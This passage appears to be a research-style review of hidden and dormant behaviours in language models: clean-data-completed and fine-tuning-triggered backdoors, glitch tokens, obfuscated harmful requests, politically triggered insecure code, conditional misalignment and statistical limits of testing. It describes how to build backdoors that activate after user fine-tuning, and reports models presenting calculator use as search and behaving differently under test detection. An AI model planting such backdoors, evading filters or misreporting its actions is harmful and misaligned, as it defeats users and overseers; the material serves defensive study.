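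With the researchers' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give an L of about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists raises L to 0.76, while adding unrelated clean data, with q = 0, leaves it at 0.03. This agrees with another experiment, in which the German disappeared when general instruction data replaced the clean lists. But the equation doesn't explain how a different model learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data.

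The effect also occurred in an image classifier. The researchers put a white patch on the digits 0 to 4, labeled them all as 7, and then tested the patch on other digits. The network mistook 9.8% of them for a 7. When the researchers added 9,000 unpatched, correctly labeled examples of 0 to 4, the rate rose to 60.5%. Adding the same number of other digits instead lowered it to 6.2%, so the increase came from the contrast between patched and unpatched examples of the same digits, not from the amount of data.

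A safety technique can also supply the trigger. Some developers train a model on examples of cheating paired with an instruction to cheat, hoping that it will behave well without the instruction. Qwen trained only on such examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction. When 80% of the examples were clean and had a normal instruction, the rate was 15.7%.

These results do not really conflict with the finding by Souly's team that extra clean data hardly changes the number of poisoned documents a backdoor needs. Souly's team always trained its models on plenty of clean text, so the contrast between clean and poisoned text was probably there from the start. Clarke and colleagues worked with small models and did not test pre-training. Still, someone who checks a suspicious batch of data by training a model on it alone could find no backdoor, then create one by adding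 the batch to the rest of the data.

### Fine-tuning as the trigger

Researchers who study fine-tuning by users often ask whether a backdoor survives it. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), for example, describes tests of fine-tuning on clean data of the same kind as the poisoned data, then on programming and math problems. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) instead made fine-tuning the trigger. Their models behave normally when a user downloads them but misbehave after the user trains them on harmless data.

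To build such a model, the attacker rehearses the user's fine-tuning. At each step, the attacker copies the model, fine-tunes the copy briefly on general instructions and measures how much it misbehaves. The attacker then adjusts the original so that the next copy will misbehave more. In outline, the training minimizes this sum:

loss = λ₁ · L_clean(θ) + λ₂ · L_bad(ft(θ)) + λ₃ · L_bad(θ + noise)

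Here θ is the model's weights, and ft(θ) is the weights after the rehearsed fine-tuning. L_clean keeps the released model close to a normal one, and L_bad is low when a model misbehaves. The last term adds random changes to the weights, which helps the attack work with kinds of fine-tuning the attacker did not rehearse. Like an ordinary backdoor, this attack balances good and bad behavior, but the bad behavior appears after fine-tuning and doesn't need a trigger in the prompt.

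In one test, the planted behavior was to mention McDonald's. A model called Phi-2 did so in 0.3% of its answers before fine-tuning on math problems and in 65.3% afterward. In another test, researchers tampered with a Llama model with 3 billion parameters so that fine-tuning would remove its safeguards. It complied with 3.1% of harmful requests before training on medical questions and 92.1% afterward. The same training raised an untampered model's rate to only 22.5%.

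The attack did not always work. Fine-tuning on general instructions hardly activated the advertising, because it directly taught the model to answer normally. In tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, the trigger depended heavily on the user's settings, although they call it robust. On medical data, a smaller Llama model produced the advertisement 43.6% of the time at the standard learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) and 0.6% of the time at double that rate. An attacker who publishes a model for thousands of people may not need the attack to work for all of them. The largest model tested had 3 billion parameters, so the results for larger ones are unknown.

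A simpler way to get this effect is to plant a backdoor and then cover it up. *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (2024) describes image classifiers in which the last layers cancel a backdoor in the earlier ones. Fine-tuning disrupts this cancellation and the backdoor reappears, much as happened after the pirate training. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) extends the idea to image encoders, which are networks that turn pictures into numbers for other systems to use. It covers cases where the user retrains the whole network.

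### When a clean test result expires

A test result applies to the weights that the testers examined and is no longer valid once training continues, even if the later trainers are all honest and their data are clean. Before reinforcement learning, a tester could have sent Haiku hundreds of questions without seeing it contact the server.

Software engineers' standard answer to this problem is to save their tests and rerun them after every change. For a language model, saved tests can stop revealing a backdoor once the model has been trained on them. The near misses in Sleeper Agents helped reveal the backdoor until the team trained on them, and after that they produced only good answers. Developers therefore need to keep some of their test prompts out of training.

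The last people to train a model may be customers who never see the developer's tests. They are likely to check whether the model has improved at their own task, but a hospital that tests only medical answers could easily miss that the model now complies with harmful requests. Gloaguen and colleagues advise users to repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning. In their experiments, the planted behavior appeared within a few hundred steps, early enough for a user to notice it before training finished.

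## Inputs that set off behavior nobody planted

Language models also have dormant behaviors that nobody planted. Some come from gaps in the training text, and others from patterns in it that the developers never noticed. The trigger can be a single odd token, a strange spelling, an irrelevant place name or a request for a certain answer format.

### Tokens that rarely occur in training

In early 2023, when asked to repeat the string " SolidGoldMagikarp", ChatGPT replied "distribute". In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) describe finding such strings by accident. They were grouping the tokens of GPT models by their vectors, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model, and the same few strange tokens kept appearing near the centers of the groups.

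Rumbelow and Watkins then had a version of GPT-3 repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. It repeated most of them correctly. When given the strange ones, it said it couldn't hear the user, gave an unrelated word or replied with an insult. After further checks with ChatGPT, 374 problem tokens remained. About 241 were fragments of familiar words, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT repeated as "physics". The other 133 or so had odder effects. Some led to different answers to the same prompt, even at a setting where the answer should never change. The researchers guessed that several possible next tokens had almost equal scores, so tiny rounding errors determined which one the model picked.

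A token can be in the vocabulary but rarely occur in training because developers build the vocabulary first, often from different text. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often, adds it as a new token and repeats. A string only has to be common in that text to become a token. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, traced several strange tokens in the coding model StarCoder2 to single documents, including one that repeated a long run of mock Latin to show how long a Java variable name can be. The method also leaves behind fragments of longer tokens. In building " TheNitromeFan", it first creates " TheNitrome", which then rarely occurs alone because the longer token replaces it.

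In most models, training adjusts a token's input vector only when the token occurs in the text. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. For a token that never occurs, only the decay remains:

vector after t steps = (1 − ηλ)ᵗ · starting vector

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, for example, the vector shrinks to about 5% of its original length after 100,000 steps. Without weight decay, the vector stays at its starting value. In both cases, the later layers receive numbers they were never trained to handle.

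Developers can therefore look for these tokens in the weights before sending the model any prompts. Land and Bartolo's method ranks tokens by the length of their input vectors, shortest first. Some models use the same vectors for input and output, so length is less informative. Training adjusts output vectors at every step, and it pushes the vectors of all unused tokens in roughly the same direction, because none of them is ever the correct next token. For these models, the method averages the vectors of tokens known to be unused and compares every other token with that average:

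distance = 1 − (e · u) / (|e| |u|)

Here e is the token's vector and u is the average. A distance near zero means the two point in nearly the same direction. The method then takes the most suspicious 2% of tokens and prompts the model to repeat each one. It confirms a token if the model always gives it a probability below 1% on prompts that make a normal token very likely.

The second step is necessary because a short vector can have other causes, as a reader of *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* pointed out. In OLMo, a model with public training data, the method confirmed 175 tokens, compared with 191 when the same prompts were run on the whole vocabulary. Across the models tested, confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary.

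The number depends heavily on whether the vocabulary was built from text similar to the model's training data. Land and Bartolo confirmed 67 tokens in the largest GPT-2 model. They confirmed 200 in GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's vocabulary but was trained on different text. Those 200 include " SolidGoldMagikarp", which was not among the tokens confirmed in GPT-2. They confirmed only 10 in GPT-NeoX, whose vocabulary and weights come from the same dataset.

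### Glitch tokens in newer models

Researchers now call these strings glitch tokens and have several other ways to find them. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes one detector that looks for dense clusters of unusual vectors and another that looks for tokens after which the model's next-token predictions are most uncertain.

The problem persists in recent models. Tang, Qi and colleagues (*GlitchPatch*, 2026) tested every token in ten open-weight models and classed 11.9% to 19.5% of the vocabulary as glitch tokens. Their definition is much broader than the one used in 2024, so these figures don't show that the problem has grown. They asked each model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters, and classed it as a glitch token if the model made a single mistake. For 15% to 29% of the glitch tokens, the model failed only the counting task, which is a poor test of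 whether it can use a word.

Many of the other failures do affect ordinary work. In one example, a model correctly described an icon library when the user wrote "fort awesome", but a game about building forts when the user wrote "fortawesome". Tang and colleagues also sampled 2,000 glitch tokens in each of five models and used them in questions, copying tasks and code. The models failed at least one of the three tasks for 70.7% of the tokens. A product name or database field could trigger such a mistake without anyone noticing that the token was unusual.

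One way to repair a glitch token is to delete the rule that creates it, so that the model receives the token's smaller pieces instead. In one Qwen model, this fixed 41% of the glitch tokens but broke 6.5% of the normal ones, and the total number of glitch tokens rose. For example, deleting the rule for the fragment "rastructure" also broke "Infrastructure", because the tokenizer builds the whole word from that fragment.

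GlitchPatch instead leaves the rules unchanged and replaces only the glitch token with other tokens that spell the same text. It chooses the replacement in advance by testing different token sequences on the model. This fixed 85% of the glitch tokens on average. The models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of harmful requests containing glitch tokens before the repair and 6.1% after it, although the text of the requests was the same.

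This is one of the few dormant behaviors in a model that developers can repair much as they would repair a program. The fix is a lookup table outside the weights, so any input without a listed token reaches the model unchanged. Developers have to rebuild the table whenever they change the weights or the tokenizer.

### Misspelled, encoded and incomplete text

A message can also be unusual as a whole even if its tokens are common. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, Maddula (2026) rewrote each of 300 harmful requests in six ways, such as adding emojis, replacing letters with digits or encoding the text in Base64, a format that represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Five small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, answered the original and all six rewrites of each request.

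Safety tests often record only whether a model refused. Maddula sorted responses into four categories: harmful help, safe responses, misunderstandings of the request, and answers too garbled or incomplete to classify. The table omits the last category, which never exceeded 1.4%.

| Form of the request | Harmful help | Safe response | Misunderstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 22.9% | 76.9% | 0.3% |
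| Emojis added | 20.3% | 79.6% | 0.1% |
| Invisible characters added | 17.2% | 82.1% | 0.7% |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 16.9% | 76.3% | 6.3% |
| Digits in place of letters, with emojis | 2.4% | 60.4% | 36.5% |
| Several changes combined | 2.4% | 62.4% | 34.5% |
| Base64 | 0.1% | 32.9% | 65.6% |

Of the 343 plain requests that had produced harmful help, the models misunderstood 299 when they were encoded in Base64 and responded safely to only 34. A test that recorded only harmful help would make the models seem almost perfectly safe. A later model that decodes Base64 better might give harmful help again, so developers should not credit the low rate of harmful help to safety training.

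The misunderstandings were often hard to spot from the answer alone. Mistral 7B would write that it had decoded a message and then respond with something unrelated. It gave a recipe for tomato sauce in response to an encoded request about attacking a database, and the opening lines of *Hamlet* in response to one about ransomware. In another case, it treated "573p-by-573p", a disguised "step-by-step", as the dimensions of an image. Llama 3.1 8B used Cyrillic text in its answers to 23 of the 300 requests with look-alike letters.

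The figures for harmful help mostly reflect one model, Mistral 7B, which produced 85% of the harmful answers and complied with 91% of the plain requests. The study had no harmless requests for comparison, so it can't show whether the models misread all text in these formats or only harmful text. For the most heavily altered requests, a human grader chose "misunderstood" less often than the automated grader did, so the automated grader's "misunderstood" rates for those requests may be too high.

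Larger models can also respond strangely to text that seems incomplete. In *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a 2026 forum discussion, users reported that a short, ordinary phrase made Claude Opus 5 write what a user might have sent instead of an assistant's answer. The person who started the discussion thought the model was treating the message as unfinished and continuing it, as a model does before its developer trains it to act as an assistant. If so, an ability from pre-training survived the later training, and the right input was enough to bring it back.

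The evidence is informal. One user saw the behavior in about 70% of attempts. Another never saw it in more than 30 attempts on the website but triggered it through Anthropic's programming interface. Small changes in punctuation changed the result, and some users later found that the phrase had stopped working. Tang and colleagues cite the case as a recent example of a glitch token, but the phrase consisted of common words, so rare tokens are an unlikely cause.

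### Irrelevant words that lead to worse code

A trigger can also be clear but irrelevant to the task. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, on 50 programming tasks. The researchers added phrases such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet" to the system prompt and tried 121 combinations, including one with nothing added. The model answered each version of each task five times, and another language model graded the code.

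Without the added words, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code, compared with 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike found that references to the Uyghurs, a mainly Muslim ethnic group, and to Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote secure, working code to process PayPal payments when the prompt didn't mention Tibet. For an institution in Tibet, it put secret values directly into the code, handled user data insecurely and made errors that stopped the program from running, yet still wrote that it was following PayPal's best practices. In a follow-up test, the model built a website for a Uyghur community without any real login check, which left the administrator's page open to everyone. Its versions of a football fan site had less serious flaws.

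This kind of dependence would be easier to rule out in a conventional program. If the code that checks a password never reads the client's location, the location cannot affect the result, and a programmer can confirm this by following the data. A language model has no such separation, because attention can carry information from any earlier token into the code the model is writing.

CrowdStrike tentatively suggests that DeepSeek trained the model to follow Chinese rules on political content, and that the model learned to associate certain groups with something negative. This association may then have affected the model's behavior in general, including its programming. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code, but says it doesn't have enough information to determine the cause.

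Another result makes it plausible that political training had some effect. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. In some cases, it planned the full solution in its written reasoning, then replied only that it couldn't help. The researchers ran the model without DeepSeek's app or any outside filter, so the refusals must have come from the weights. But they don't explain the security flaws, because refusing to write code is different from writing it badly.

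The 27.2% figure is also less certain than it looks. The model gave only 250 answers for each combination of words. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers, chance alone would produce a gap this large in about 3% of comparisons, or three or four out of 120. The grading model was wrong on 9% of the 85 answers that a person checked. The pattern is better evidence than any single percentage, because the words that lowered quality were the ones that political training would be expected to affect. Researchers could test CrowdStrike's explanation by checking whether the same words worsen the model's advice on subjects other than programming.

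### Broad misbehavior from narrow training

CrowdStrike's explanation draws on a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Other narrow training data can have the same effect. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on medical, financial or sports data gave misaligned answers to between 26.8% and 34.5% of test prompts about other subjects.

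A few dozen ordinary questions would reveal misbehavior this frequent, so it is not really dormant. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that common remedies, such as mixing the bad examples with good ones, can make it dormant until something triggers it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions. When the team changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

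The trigger can also be the format of the answer. GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversations, rarely gave misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the system prompt told it to write its answer as a piece of text in the programming language Python, 31.2% of its answers were misaligned. The questions still had nothing to do with programming, but the format resembled the insecure code it was trained on.

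Training GPT-4o on good examples after the insecure code worked better than mixing the two. After 10,000 such examples, the rate with the Python format was only 0.41%, though still about ten times the rate without it.

These experiments resemble the finding by Clarke's team that clean data can complete a backdoor. But here the model also learned much more than the examples contained, since a recipe with a poisonous ingredient has little in common with bad advice for a bored traveler.

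### How ninety harmless answers created a trigger

A follow-up by Betley's team introduced the term "inductive backdoor" for a backdoor that a model learns by generalizing from its training examples rather than memorizing them. Dubiński and colleagues describe and extend one of the team's experiments, in which a trigger made GPT-4.1 claim to be Adolf Hitler, although no training example identified him.

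The training data contained 90 questions with answers that fit Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favorite composer. Each answer alone could be true of many people. Every question included an instruction to put the answer between a start marker and an end marker. The data also contained 3,000 ordinary answers to general questions and math problems, without this format.

After the training, the model normally identified itself as ChatGPT and behaved well. When a prompt asked for the special format, it identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 11% of the standard test questions, none of which were about Hitler's life.

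The model already had plenty of information about Hitler from pre-training. Training could fit the 90 answers by storing each separately, or by making the model take on the one character that explains them all. The second way also changes answers to questions outside the training data, such as what the model's name is. Because the format occurred only with these 90 answers, it became the trigger. A reviewer reading the examples one at a time would have found nothing wrong.

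Some developers try to prevent this kind of generalization with inoculation prompting, the technique that Clarke's team tested on examples of cheating. Dubiński and colleagues added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training examples and trained ten models. In nine of them, the Hitler persona largely disappeared when the prompt contained only the special format. When the researchers put the instruction back into the system prompt, the models called themselves Hitler almost every time. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back in many cases, as did a harmless request to be funny when roleplaying. The results varied widely between training runs, and a different inoculation instruction worked much better.

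The team also used inoculation on models trained to write insecure code. Some harmless instructions, such as one to seek the truth, triggered misaligned answers in these models. Such answers were especially common with an instruction to be unafraid of offending "people who are politically correct" and to reflect the tone of the post, which is very close to the old lines that xAI blamed for Grok's posts in July 2025. The same instruction did not cause misaligned answers in the original GPT-4.1 or in a version trained on secure code. This shows that a line in the system prompt can be harmless in one model and a trigger in another, though it doesn't reveal how xAI trained Grok.

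The poisonous recipes and the biography were artificial datasets, and it is less clear how often ordinary training produces such triggers. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Murray and colleagues found unintended behaviors in leading commercial models and attributed them to differences in format and style between parts of the training data. Such differences also produced the triggers in the recipe and biography experiments.

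### Strings that resemble a planted trigger

Even a planted backdoor can have triggers that nobody planned. The Gaperon models switched to French after most rearrangements of their Latin trigger phrase. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two models, each with about 7 billion parameters, to comply with harmful requests that contained a planted word or phrase. They then put fragments of that trigger, instead of the whole, in 50 new requests.

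| String in the request | Llama 2 complied | Qwen 2.5 complied |
|---|---|---|
| BadMagic (planted) | 70% | 50% |
| BadMag | 66% | 38% |
| BadM | 32% | 48% |
| Magic | 36% | 18% |
| gic | 32% | 6% |

Other triggers gave similar results. In Llama 2, "2024" alone worked on 54% of the requests, compared with 66% for the planted phrase "Current year: 2024".

Li and colleagues' own figures don't support their conclusion that a trigger's exact form and position hardly matter. In Qwen, "gic" worked on only three of the 50 requests. In Llama 2, another trigger, "Discussing OpenAI", worked on 66% of requests when it came first but on only 18% when it came last.

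The comparison also lacks a compliance rate for the same requests with no trigger. The training might have made the models more willing to comply with any harmful request, in which case the fragments would seem to work even if they had no effect. This is unlikely to explain much in Qwen, where the rate for "gic" was low. In Llama 2, however, every fragment worked at least 30% of the time, so it could explain a large part of the results.

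How closely a string must match the planted trigger seems to depend on what else the model trained on. Similar phrases rarely worked in the experiments by Souly's team, which used a large amount of ordinary text, and in Sleeper Agents they stopped working after adversarial training. One factor is whether training included similar strings with normal answers, which the person planting the backdoor may not have considered.

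### Searching for a trigger that nobody chose

Someone who plants a backdoor usually wants it to work reliably and stay hidden, so the typical trigger rarely occurs by accident and strongly changes the model's behavior when it appears. Investigators can look for that combination even if they don't know the trigger. Unplanned triggers often lack both features. A fishing trip, for example, is an ordinary subject, and it caused misaligned answers less than a tenth of the time.

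Nobody has tried to hide an unplanned trigger, however, and it often reflects something in the training process. A developer who knows that the fine-tuning data contained bad fish recipes can test the model with questions about fishing, and a developer with the weights can list suspicious tokens before release. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activations on a question before narrow fine-tuning could help predict how misaligned its answer to that question would be afterward. Developers might use such predictions to choose which questions to test most often.

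Outsiders usually have to guess both the trigger and the behavior. CrowdStrike acknowledges that political bias in a Chinese model was fairly easy to anticipate. If mentioning dentists or bicycles had caused the same rise in insecure code, its researchers would probably not have thought to look for it.

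## What testing on samples can show about rare behavior

Testers who can't guess a trigger can still try a large random sample of inputs and see whether any of them sets off the behavior. This works well for common behaviors but often misses rare ones. It also works only if later inputs resemble the sample.

### The chance of missing a rare behavior

Suppose a behavior appears with probability p on each input. One test misses it with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all miss it with probability

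(1 − p)ⁿ

If a behavior has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each use, 10,000 tests have a 99% chance of missing it. Over 100 million uses, it would appear about 100 times. Testers would need about 700,000 tests for an even chance of seeing it at least once, and three million for a 95% chance.

The same formula gives an upper limit on p after n tests without a failure: the largest p that would still have a 5% chance of producing that result. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a limit of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If 10,000 tests produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that p is below 3 in 10,000. At that rate, 100 million uses could still produce 30,000 failures.

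The tests also have to be independent. Running the same 1,000 prompts ten times is not the same as running 10,000 different ones. A program in the same state will repeat its earlier results. A language model may answer differently each time, but the extra runs give information only about those 1,000 prompts.

### When the inputs change

The probability p depends on the input distribution (how often each kind of input occurs) as well as on the system. If a phrase triggers a behavior half the time and occurs in one of every 500,000 messages, p is one in a million. If a news story then puts the phrase into one of every 500 messages, p rises to one in 1,000, although nobody has changed the model.

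The formula therefore applies to real use only if the test inputs come from the same distribution. Before 19 July 2024, no rule for CrowdStrike's sensor had a specific criterion in field 21, so the chance of a crash from that fault was zero on every computer. The next rule had one, and it could crash any Windows machine that received it. Google Cloud's faulty quota check likewise caused no failures until somebody added a policy that used it. If the test distribution never includes the input that triggers a fault, a larger sample from it will not reveal the fault.

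### Why testing cannot certify very low failure rates

Aircraft engineers faced the problem of sample size decades before language models existed. Safety requirements for civil aircraft often allow fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this is not excessive, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

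In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA's Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a similar requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it runs for an average of ten billion hours before failing. Testers would expect to wait more than 1.1 million years for the first failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

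Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement does not necessarily shorten the testing. Butler and Finelli did this with data from a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Progress slows because testing finds frequent faults first and leaves the rare ones. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the expected time to the next failure grew almost fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. They also cite data on large systems that Edward Adams of IBM published in 1984. About a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. A test laboratory would almost never encounter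 any one of these faults, but 5,000 customers running the program day and night would together encounter it about once a year.

Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what to expect from a program that has never failed. If an observer starts with no other knowledge of the program and sees it run for t₀ hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for a thousand hours without a failure therefore has an even chance of running another thousand without one, but only a 0.1% chance of running another million. Similarly, GE's alarm software had run for three million hours without a failure before the 2003 blackout, which gave it only an even chance of running three million more.

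Engineers usually have other evidence, such as experience with similar products or a proof that part of the design is correct, but it would have to be very strong. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that someone who tests a system for 1,000 hours and wants even odds that it will run for a million hours without failing must already believe almost that before the test begins.

Redundancy does not avoid this problem. If two separately written programs each fail on one input in 100,000, and their failures are independent, both fail together on only one input in ten billion. But experiments have shown that separately written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are difficult for every programmer. Butler and Finelli add that confirming independence at such low rates by experiment would require the same impossible amount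 of testing.

The amount of testing needed also depends on how often the system runs. In Butler and Finelli's calculations, if each test takes a tenth of a second, testing a system that receives one input a month would take 16 days, while testing a flight-control system that receives ten inputs a second would take more than a million years. Popular language models are also at the end of this range that requires the most testing, because they answer billions of queries a day.

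Computers have become much faster since then, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that simulation now allows far more testing. They rejected a single numerical limit for all systems, but still thought that some requirements could not be demonstrated before use. They wrote that with enough simulated tests, the main doubts become whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers is right. The same doubts apply to tests of language models, in which another model often grades the answers.

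### Replaying real conversations

Developers can make tests resemble real use by drawing them from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying information, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had a new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as lying about tools or producing hateful content. The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models of the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026.

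OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares forecasts from simulated deployment with what happened after release. In 13 cases, the real rate of prohibited content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, while predictions based on the difficult prompts OpenAI normally uses were right in seven. The simulation's predicted rates were off by a median factor of 1.5.

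For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its predictions before looking at the real rates, and the results were less impressive. Overall, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It did better than that assumption mainly where rates had changed a lot, which is where a developer most needs a forecast.

The simulation can also reveal misbehavior that nobody was looking for. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". Williams and colleagues later ran an automated audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1's release, and the audit found this behavior, so the method would have caught it before release. But this was the only new kind of misalignment they knew of in those ChatGPT releases, and it was fairly common, so finding it is weak evidence that the audit would find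 a rare one.

Calculator hacking was also the largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated and real software around the model. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

OpenAI says that its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. This limit fits the formula, which gives a 37% chance that a sample of 200,000 conversations would contain no examples of a one-in-200,000 behavior. The team had about that many conversations from each of the three earlier models. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would be absent from 90% of simulations of one million conversations.

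Finding a new kind of misbehavior is harder than measuring a known one, because an auditor may not notice a single strange reply. Williams and colleagues found no new types in their audit of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. They assumed that they would notice any new type that occurred at least ten times, and that there were no more than ten new types. On those assumptions, they could be 95% confident of finding every new type that occurred in at least one in 35,000 replies.

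Another advantage of replayed conversations over most tests is that models rarely recognize them as tests. When the team asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations were real or tests, it classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% in each group of traditional tests. If a model behaves well only when it detects signs of a test, a traditional test would hide bad behavior that a replayed conversation probably would not.

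Agents are harder to simulate because their input includes whatever their tools return. A new model can't safely repeat old actions on live systems, so the team had another model imitate the tools. At first, a judge that saw a real and a simulated session side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. After the team gave the imitating model the original session, the code files and records of earlier tool use, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

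Researchers outside OpenAI don't have its private conversations. Williams and colleagues also tried 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.44-fold, up from 1.75-fold with OpenAI's conversations. Outsiders can therefore get useful estimates of common misbehavior, but they face the same limit on rare behavior.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

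Because a language model usually chooses its tokens partly at random, the same query may produce a harmful answer only once in 10,000 attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the probability of such an answer the query's elicitation probability. By measuring it, testers can tell how risky a query is even if every answer they have seen was harmless.

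The team used Claude models and queries that asked how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which they could calculate from the model's token scores without waiting for the model to write it. They then looked at how the highest elicitation probability grew as the number of queries increased. With Q(n) as the level that only one query in n reaches, the pattern was roughly

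−log Q(n) = C · n^(−k)

The constants C and k come from the ten riskiest queries in the sample. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 produces the behavior once in a million attempts, and the riskiest in 1,000 produces it once in 10,000. These probabilities are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk in size by a third, and it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The riskiest query in 10,000 would then produce the behavior about once in 460 attempts, and the riskiest in 100,000 about once in 60.

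When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, their method underestimated the highest risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries rather than only the riskiest, underestimated it 72% of the time.

Small risks can also add up across many queries, even if no single query is very dangerous. If people send 100,000 queries and each has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing the behavior, the chance that it appears at least once is 63%. The team saw small risks add up this way in its data.

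A forecast from ten queries depends heavily on which ten were sampled, and it applies only to larger numbers of the same kind of query. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users start asking different kinds of questions, and they point out that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

### Estimating events too rare to sample

Testers can sometimes estimate how often a rare event happens by making it common, counting it, and correcting for the change, a method called importance sampling. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply this method to a model's answers to a single query. They adjust the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version, which they use to generate answers. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful answer, each occurrence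 of that answer counts as a thousandth of a case.

One method can use 500 answers to estimate the probability of a behavior that appears in about one in 10,000 answers. Ordinary sampling with 500 answers would miss that behavior 95% of the time. But the method deals only with randomness in the model's output, and someone still has to choose the query.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, asked instead how often a model would produce a particular token when given random inputs from a precisely defined distribution, such as random English words. The models were tiny, with one to four layers, so the researchers could find the true probabilities by running more than four billion inputs. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and limited each estimation method to the computation needed for 65,536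 runs of the model.

Their importance sampling methods search for inputs that make the token more likely, and then weight the results:

estimate = average of [p(x) / q(x) if the token appears, otherwise 0]

Here p(x) is the input's probability under the original distribution, and q(x) is its probability under the new one. This requires the search to find at least one input that produces the token.

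Wu and Hilton also tried methods that work without finding such an input. One takes the model's final internal activations on ordinary inputs, splits each into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. With 65,536 runs, this would give about four billion artificial combinations. The estimate is the share of these that would make the model produce the token. It is accurate only if the two parts vary independently, which they may not.

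Importance sampling gave better results in these experiments, but it can't handle every case. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a number that looks random. Finding an input that produces a chosen number is infeasible, but the number's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Wu and Hilton hope that methods based on activations could eventually estimate the probability of harmful behavior in a similar way, without finding an input that triggers it.

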